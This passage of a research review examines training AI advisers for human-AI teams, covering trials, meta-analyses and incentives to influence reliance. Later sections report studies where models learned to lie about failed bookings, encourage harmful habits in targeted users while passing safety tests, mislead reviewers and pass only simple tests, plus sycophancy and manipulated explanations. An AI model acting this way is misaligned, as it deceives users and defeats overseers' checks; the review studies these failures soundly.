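| Noti and Chen | 1,096 real | When to advise | Constant advice | 1.1 points (quadratic), 4.4 (linear) | Only on the linear score |
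| Buçinca and colleagues | 316 and 964 real | Kind and timing of help | Constant recommendations | Significant both times | In one subgroup each time |
| Hemmer and colleagues | 196 real | Which cases to hand over | AI alone | 4.2 points | Yes, by calculation |
| Amin and colleagues, single model | Simulated | Model | Standard model | 1.8 points | Yes, by 5.9 points |
| Amin and colleagues, ensemble | Simulated | Two models and routing | Standard model | 6.0 points | No, 7.5 points below |
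| Bansal and colleagues, draft | Simulated | Model | Log-loss model | At most 1.8 points on real data | – |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Simulated | Rules and when to advise | Ordinary adviser | −1.1 to 19.2 points on credit data | – |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Simulated | Model and deferral | Separate training | 1.2 points with a typical annotator | – |
| Wilder and colleagues | Recorded answers | Model and deferral | Fixed model with deferral | 9–39% lower average loss on galaxies | – |
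| Dvijotham and colleagues | Recorded readings | Deferral rule | Tool alone | 3.4 points more cancers found, 3.0 more healthy women cleared | Yes |
| Hamade and colleagues | Simulated weak player | Chess partner | Strong engine as partner | 5 to 16.5 points above an even score | – |

Among the experiments with real people, only Mahmood and colleagues retrained a classifier to give better advice. The gain was seven points over the standard model, but it comes from one experiment on one set of images, with deliberately limited models. Training also produced the gains for CollabLLM and for Yu and colleagues' agent, but their tasks are too different to confirm the size of the seven-point gain.

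The evidence for choosing when to advise is broader. Noti and Chen's experiment and both of Buçinca and colleagues' found that selective help beat constant help, on unrelated tasks and with many more people. The gain was small in Noti and Chen's experiment and relied on unrealistic information in Buçinca and colleagues'. Developers can still try selective help without changing the model, and Noti and Chen's policy needed only past predictions and the person's first estimate. Hemmer and colleagues also achieved their gain without retraining the classifier for the team, by training a separate network to predict people's errors.

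These experiments are weaker evidence about professionals. The people in the accuracy experiments were mostly online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, often for 10 to 15 minutes. A radiologist has more knowledge that the model lacks, and may be harder to persuade. The quiz players had expertise, but Gor and colleagues didn't randomly assign them different kinds of advice, so we can't tell from the matches which design would have helped them most.

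Short sessions also don't show how people change over time. When the two agents disagreed, the quiz players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds of a tournament, in sessions of about two hours. An acceptance model fitted to the early rounds would have underestimated how well these players could use advice by the end.

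## Does training for the team still help when the model is much better than the person?

In experiments like those on WoofNette, researchers deliberately held the models at about human accuracy. Outside such experiments, models keep improving, so the person is better on fewer and fewer cases. Eventually she may do best by accepting every answer the model gives.

### How the best policy changes

In the earlier example with 100 cases, the person alone is right on 90% of the 60 cases where she is confident and on half of the other 40. The table pairs her with three models of increasing strength, assuming that nothing else shows which cases she or the model will get right.

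| Model's accuracy on confident / unsure cases | Model alone | Best policy | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 45% | 60 | She decides everything | 74 |
| 80% / 75% | 78 | She decides the 60, the model decides the 40 | 84 |
| 95% / 90% | 93 | The model decides everything | 93 |

The team outperforms both the person and the model only in the middle row. In the last row, the final decision is always the model's answer, so the team's accuracy equals the model's standalone accuracy and the team loss becomes the ordinary loss. Dvijotham and colleagues found a similar result with their two strongest tuberculosis tools, which no deferral rule could improve much.

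The change comes sooner when the person's effort counts against utility. If a mistake subtracts 1 and working through a case subtracts 0.2, the person should no longer work through the confident cases once the model gets 80% of them right. The middle model could then decide every case with no loss of utility.

With the strongest model, the team can still get more or fewer than 93 cases right. If the person keeps her own answers on the 60 confident cases, the team gets only 54 + 36 = 90 right. If she accepts everything except two answers that she correctly recognises as wrong, it gets 95. To do this, she needs some information the model lacks, but she doesn't have to be better than the model at any kind of case. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the same is true in groups of forecasters, where a weaker member whose errors are unrelated to the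 others' can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

In their Bayesian framework, Amin and colleagues prove that a person who double-counts the evidence she shares with an AI can form a complementary team only with AIs within a certain range of strength. If the AI is too strong, the organisation does better using it alone, because she misuses its advice. If the AI is too weak, it can lower her accuracy, as in Kong and colleagues' formula. The range narrows as the person and the AI share more evidence.

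### The average result of combining people and AI

Experiments suggest that people often fall short of a stronger AI even when they can see its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

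The second comparison depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with AIs that were 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, working with the AI raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

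That explanation is plausible but untested, since the tasks also differed in other ways. The meta-analysis didn't compare training objectives, so it can't show whether team training would have helped. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result is mainly evidence against letting someone who performs worse than the AI make that decision.

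Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation.

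### Why two good judgements can be hard to combine

Part of the difficulty would remain even if people knew exactly how sure to be. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more agents who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and a deterministic rule that turns these probabilities into an answer. They prove that a rule can be guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent only if it always follows the same agent. The one meaningful exception is that it may follow another agent who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

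In this invented example, a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that 100 patients are ill:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 8 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 80 patients that the doctor puts at 90%, 72 are ill, and of the 20 she puts at 40%, 8 are ill. The same numbers hold for the AI, and each diagnoses 84 of the 100 patients correctly. But a rule that follows whoever is more confident gets only 76 right, because it classifies all 16 patients on whom they disagree as ill. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

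Anyone who had this table could get 96 right by treating the patients on whom the two agree and nobody else. Calibration doesn't provide that information, because it describes each agent separately. Developers have to learn it from past cases that record both judgements and the truth, as in learning to defer, or have good reason to think that the two judgements are independent. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so a simple rule may still work well on most real tasks.

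For a strong model, the exception suggests that it is safe to let the AI decide and have the person override it only when she is certain it is wrong. But "certain" here means that she is never wrong when she feels certain, which is hard for anyone to achieve.

### Recent trials in medicine, law and forecasting

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, looked at an AI's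 answer and its sources, and could then revise their own answer.

The legal trial concerned default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the case files.

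| Trial | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 90% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if second |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Worledge and colleagues (average of seven requirements) | 88% | 93% | 94% |

In all three medical trials, the AI working alone scored highest, although in *From Tool to Teammate* its lead over the teams was not statistically significant.

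Chanda and colleagues report that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions and the physicians' final answers were right in 608. Physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions after seeing the right one from the AI, and a right final answer in 31 where the AI was wrong. Compared with the AI alone, the physicians' knowledge therefore added about four percentage points to the team's accuracy, but their failure to use right advice took away about nine. If they had accepted all of the AI's right answers and still rejected those 31 wrong ones, they would have been right 92% of the time, more often than the AI.

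The law students came closest to complementarity. With the AI's help, they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were not statistically significant. They more clearly saved effort, spending 25.9% less time on each requirement than students without the AI. The case files averaged 55 pages, and checking a quotation is faster than searching for it. AI help doesn't always save time, though. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

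In forecasting, how people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) analysed 77 people's forecasts on questions from a real-money prediction market. The score is the average squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number | Score |
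|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| Four language models alone (average) | 4 | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

People with an AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people alone. The nine who reasoned with the AI beat the best models, which scored 4.6, but this is weak evidence. Ming afterwards sorted people by how they had used the AI, and everyone worked in teams of three, so the nine results aren't independent. The nine people's lead over the average model also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

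Another possibility is to let the AI combine the judgements. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes the final forecast and can use the market price, which reflects the views of many human traders. On one set of questions, the AI with the price did better than the market alone, scoring 7.5 on Ming's scale against the market's 9.6. The AI also did better with the price than without it, so people's knowledge still helped a strong forecaster when no person had to decide whether to accept its advice.

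### Do strong models make team objectives unnecessary?

Training for the team helps little if the model is better than the person on every kind of case and the organisation is allowed to let it decide. Moving a model's errors to other cases helps mainly when the model has low capacity. Developers may also achieve more by replacing the model than by improving how people use it. In Chanda and colleagues' tests without physicians, the same system running on GPT-5 was right on 93.0% of 2,207 questions from the larger collection. Physicians could have reached about the same accuracy, 92%, by making much better use of the weaker model's advice, although the questions were not the same.

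Current models aren't better than people at every kind of work, however. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, so the professionals' lead is shrinking quickly, but they still did better on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

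On such work, the team has to decide which projects to give the AI and how to check the results. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an earlier round of the index, gives 11.5 hours as the median time a professional needs for a project. If a client tries the AI first and it succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client saves an average of 4.7 hours of professional work per project. Trying the AI first is worthwhile only if checking its work takes less than 4.7 hours, ignoring the price of the AI and assuming that an hour of checking costs as much as an hour of the work. Another AI can't yet do the checking reliably. In that round, automated reviewers overstated two models' success rates by about 2.5 and 3 times. One model submitted a fake rendering that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file.

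Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can also keep a person in charge of decisions that an AI would make better. The court assistant that Worledge and colleagues built, for example, leaves every final decision to staff attorneys and judges. What matters then is how much better people do with the AI than without it, which depends on more than the model's accuracy. When the physicians in the skin disease study were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect model would raise their accuracy only from 71% to about 90%.

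People may accept more good advice as they learn how reliable a model is. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, calls for experiments that include such learning. The role in which people add value may also change as models improve. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes such a change in its review of chess research.

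Developers can also change how the advice looks, but more persuasive advice isn't always better. When the physicians thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of the right answers that could correct their own mistakes, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the AI was wrong and they had the right answer, they kept it only 35% of the time if they saw support, compared with 92% if they saw none.

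## Does a team objective reward a model for influencing people's reliance?

A team loss can reward an adviser for influencing people as well as for being right. It does so whenever the acceptance model lets the adviser's output change how often a person takes its advice.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

Suppose a person accepts advice with probability $p$. If the adviser's answers have an average loss of $V_m$ and her own have $V_h$, the team's expected loss is

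$$p\,V_m+(1-p)\,V_h$$

Suppose the model's loss $V_m$ is 0.2, the person's loss $V_h$ is 0.4, and the person accepts half of the model's advice. The team then loses 0.30 per case. Halving the model's loss to 0.1 lowers the team's loss to 0.25. Raising acceptance to 75% without changing the model's answers also lowers it to 0.25, so the training loss is the same for both changes.

More acceptance helps only if the adviser is better than the person. Suppose the adviser's true loss is 0.45, because the training labels were wrong or the patients have changed since training. Raising acceptance from 50% to 75% then increases the team's true loss from 0.425 to 0.438, although the measured loss falls by the same amount as before.

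In the original example, cutting the adviser's loss by 0.01 lowers the team's loss by 0.005, while one more percentage point of acceptance lowers it by 0.002. Reducing errors therefore helps the team more at first. But a model at the limit of its capacity can't easily make fewer errors, whereas it may be able to adopt a more confident tone without losing accuracy. The reward for acceptance also grows as the gap between the person's loss and the model's widens. If the adviser's loss falls to 0.05, one more percentage point of acceptance lowers the team's loss by 0.0035.

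When a model gives advice but scores worse than the person it advises, a team objective rewards it for discouraging that person from relying on it. Bansal and colleagues' linear model did this on the Fico credit data by learning to always be uncertain.

Some team losses don't reward a model for influencing people's reliance. In Mahmood and colleagues' confidence weighting, $p$ depends only on how sure the person is of her own answer, so the adviser can lower the loss only by being right more often in cases where she follows its advice. Deferral systems that hand over a case without advice don't need her to accept anything. The reward appears once $p$ depends on the model's stated confidence, as in Bansal and colleagues' threshold rule, on an adjustable display, as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, or on past agreement. Wolczynski and colleagues explicitly aim for TeamRules to give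 advice that is convincing as well as accurate.

### Agreeing with a person's confident mistakes

In the trust-based acceptance model of Amin and colleagues, a person takes the AI's advice only when she is unsure, at a rate equal to how often the AI agrees with her when she is confident. The AI's errors in those confident cases therefore don't directly reduce the team's performance, but agreeing with her in them makes her more likely to accept its advice when she is unsure.

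Suppose a person is right on 54 of the 60 cases where she is confident and 20 of the 40 where she is unsure. Two advisers are each right on 32 of the 40 unsure cases. On the other 60, one adviser is always right, and the other repeats her answers, including her six mistakes.

| | Always right where she is confident | Copies her where she is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 92 | 86 |
| Agrees with her on confident cases | 90% | 100% |
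| Extra right answers for the team | 10.8 | 12 |
| Team total | 84.8 | 86 |

The team loss favours the copy, although it never warns her about the mistakes she is least likely to catch herself.

The reward for copying has limits. Amin and colleagues show that, with two possible answers and independent errors, each point of model accuracy on the confident cases adds $2\alpha-1$ points of agreement, where $\alpha$ is the user's own accuracy on those cases. If $\alpha$ is 90%, the gain is 0.8 points, so improving accuracy is a good way to raise agreement. Only the last ten points of agreement require copying the user's errors, and a model can copy only the errors it can predict, such as common misconceptions or prejudices, but not random slips. Amin and colleagues warn that an AI built to agree may reinforce poor decisions.

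The copy's advantage also depends on her never changing her mind when she is confident. If the accurate adviser could talk her out of a fifth of her six mistakes, the two teams would tie. Real people may be more willing to change their minds, as even highly confident quiz players were in Gor and colleagues' matches. But training relies on the acceptance model, so an adviser could learn to accommodate stubbornness that its user doesn't have.

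### Explanations designed to change decisions

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested influence alone. They kept an AI's recommendations the same and changed only the explanations, which showed how much each feature of a case had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to recommendations with ordinary explanations, then trained a small neural network to predict their decisions. The network was right 65–79% of the time, depending on the task. To influence a decision, the researchers started with random contribution scores in the explanation and adjusted them by gradient descent until the network predicted the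 decision they wanted. The scores had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation but had no other connection to how the AI had reached it, and the method didn't need access to the AI.

In one experiment, the researchers played an attacker who wanted biased decisions. For example, they chose scores to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Participants made significantly less fair decisions on income, reoffending and biased text than people who saw ordinary explanations, by at least one of two measures. The difference on toxic text was only marginally significant.

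In the other experiment, the target was the best available estimate of the truth, made by statistically combining people's independent judgements with the AI's. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy on the same three tasks, but not on toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants didn't seem to notice either kind of manipulation. They rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Good results therefore don't show that people understood what influenced them. The experiment did not include an honest alternative to the helpful version, in which the researchers would have shown people the combined estimate and told them where it came from.

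### What models learn when the reward is approval

Li and Yin chose their targets deliberately, but a model can also learn manipulation that nobody intended. The clearest evidence of this comes from training models on people's approval instead of team results.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant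 learned to encourage those habits. Both behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

The assistant also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave those users such encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) detected no change in this model.

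Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. The researchers built settings in which bad behaviour was rewarded, and they describe one of them as unrealistic. But the result for the 2% means that the problem can arise even if most real users don't resemble the simulated ones.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder case in which models misled real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. After this training, human reviewers with a few minutes per answer approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions about long texts, reviewers approved 65% of one trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41% before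 training. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

The problem also appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because most formal tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

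More recent work finds the same tendency in reward models, which developers train to predict the replies people prefer. For each of many prompts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 replies that agreed with a user's misconception with 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. They scored the corrections higher on most of the rest, so training on these scores doesn't reward agreement everywhere. But a model that can recognise the prompts where agreement scores higher can learn to agree on those.

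### What changes when the reward is a right answer

A team loss compares the final decision with a known answer, such as a biopsy result, which the model can't change by influencing the radiologist. If the model persuades her to accept a wrong diagnosis, the team's loss on that case goes up. Similarly, a booking assistant rewarded for tickets that actually exist would gain nothing by falsely claiming to have booked one.

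This protection is important, but it works case by case only if the adviser can distinguish its good advice from its bad. Suppose a person and an adviser disagree on 100 two-choice cases, and the adviser is right on 70. The person follows half of the good advice and half of the bad. The table compares two ways training might change this.

| | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Team right |
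|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 |
| More forceful tone | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Clearer signs of which advice to trust | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 80 |

Clearer signs improve the team's performance more than a forceful tone does, but the adviser needs information about its own errors to provide them. It can adopt a forceful tone without that information. The team objective still rewards the tone because the adviser is right more often than not, even though the tone leads the person to accept nine more wrong answers.

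The protection also depends on how well developers measure the outcome. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem, because human reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward resembled a measure of the outcome but covered only what a hurried reviewer would check. The trained model wrote programs that passed the simple tests but failed harder ones, and its programs became less readable. The rate at which reviewers approved wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

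Some tasks have no independently correct answer because success depends on what the person wants. A model rewarded for satisfying people can then earn the reward by changing what they want. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which the booking assistant lied, for example, it learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. Influencing a radiologist doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so a team loss should be safer in radiology than in an assistant that helps people plan their lives.

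None of these experiments trained an adviser on a team loss with correct answers and then looked for manipulation. The reward for influence follows from the formula, but we don't know how strongly a model would respond to it in real training.

### Incentives to change people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this kind of reward more generally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a news recommender that developers score by how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the model to act on it.

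Their simplest test has a model predict two numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both is best at each step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable later, and so easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way didn't learn to exploit this. When the researchers trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the models often did. The loss was the same, but selection favoured models that had earlier made their own task easier.

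The same could happen with a team loss that holds acceptance fixed. Training would not reward the adviser for persuading anyone, but a company that tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best team results might select the most persuasive. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

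Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement should count when an AI can change what a person wants. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and seeing one is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a believer, so each one he sees after that is worth +100. If an AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judging each moment by what he wants at the time, its best strategy is to convert him as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

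Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve this. It rules out influence that takes time to work or be rewarded, but it also makes a system ignore the long-term harm its influence does. Clickbait, for example, wins a click but later loses the user's trust, so only a system that looks further ahead would avoid it. OpenAI's remedy for sycophancy involves the same trade-off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback and plans to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for slowly changing what satisfies them.

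Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement scores the AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI locks in her early views, or makes her miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
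| The one she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her judgement improve, and may still influence her in unwanted ways |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her judgement develops | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| Hers about the next step only | The AI is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One that developers pick as correct | Developers have to make a moral choice for her |
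| Every one she could come to hold must prefer the result to having no AI | Doing nothing may again be the only option |

The last objective suits some advisers better than the table implies. A radiologist who trusts the tool and one who distrusts it both want to find the cancer, so influence that leads to more correct diagnoses could satisfy both. The objective becomes too strict when the person's possible selves want different things, as Bob's do.

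### Removing the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing a person. Developers first mark part of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

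In one illustration, an agent can take a short path worth 10 or a long one worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

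For a team loss, the delicate part would be the person's willingness to accept advice, so developers would hold $p$ at its default of 0.5 while scoring the adviser. Halving the adviser's errors would still lower the loss from 0.30 to 0.25, but persuasion would leave it at 0.30. Mahmood and colleagues designed their fixed weights for a different purpose, but the weights already have this effect.

The drawback is that training also stops rewarding useful influence. In the table of 100 disagreements, holding acceptance fixed removes the reward for a forceful tone, but it also removes the much larger reward for clearer signs of which advice to trust. Developers would have to provide those signs separately, for example by calibrating the adviser's confidence after training.

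A model can still change people after the incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. It also requires developers to map what causes what, measure beliefs they can't directly observe, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so developers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

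Filtering the training data is easier, but Williams and colleagues found it unreliable. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant learned to manipulate users more subtly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to protect simulated users who sought support for harmful habits, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a manipulative model could look safe.

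Developers can also restrict how the adviser persuades people. TeamRules has to state each rule's actual success rate, so training can't simply inflate its confidence. Training can still favor rules that happen to sound convincing. The restriction also prevents any gains from overstating confidence, like those in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments.

### Is more reliance on better advice simply the aim?

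The case for allowing a model to influence people's reliance is strong when people reject good advice, as physicians often did in the skin disease trial. Better persuasion would have prevented some of their errors, and accurate advice is useless if nobody follows it. On this view, a team loss works as intended when it raises acceptance of good advice.

One objection is that people haven't consented to being influenced. A radiologist who agrees to use a diagnostic tool expects its explanations to describe how it reached its answer, and she hasn't agreed to explanations that a second model wrote to change her mind. Li and Yin's participants didn't notice the influence, so they couldn't object to it. Developers could tell people about the influence, but it might then stop working. When Li and colleagues told people that their AI was overconfident, many became too reluctant to take its advice.

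A related objection is that overstated confidence takes a decision away from the person. If a tool reports 95% confidence when the true probability is 80%, a doctor can't properly weigh the risk of an operation, even if following the tool would be right for most patients.

People may also lose skill at the task, which barely affects the team's loss if they usually accept the model's advice. If a person accepts 90% of the advice and her own average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the team's loss rises by only 0.01, but it rises by the full 0.1 when the software is down. Noti and Chen saw a hint of such a decline in the unaided estimates of people who constantly received advice. Developers could add unaided performance to the objective, but they would have to keep testing people without the AI, and Buçinca and colleagues' attempt to train for later skill had mixed results.

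The most serious objection is that outcomes may be mismeasured, because this matters even to someone who cares only about good decisions. Li and Yin acknowledge that the public data they used as correct labels may contain hidden biases. A system that steers people towards biased labels makes them more biased while its measured accuracy rises. Retraining can also make the problem worse. If a hospital uses radiologists' final reports as labels for the next version of a tool, any error the tool led them to make is labelled as correct in the new training data.

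Influence is easiest to defend when it helps people tell good advice from bad. Developers can check for this using cases whose correct answers were established independently of anyone the AI has advised. They should measure how often people accept right advice and wrong advice separately, because an overall rise in acceptance doesn't show that people are judging the advice better. When Li and colleagues overstated an AI's confidence, people followed it more often but benefited less from it.
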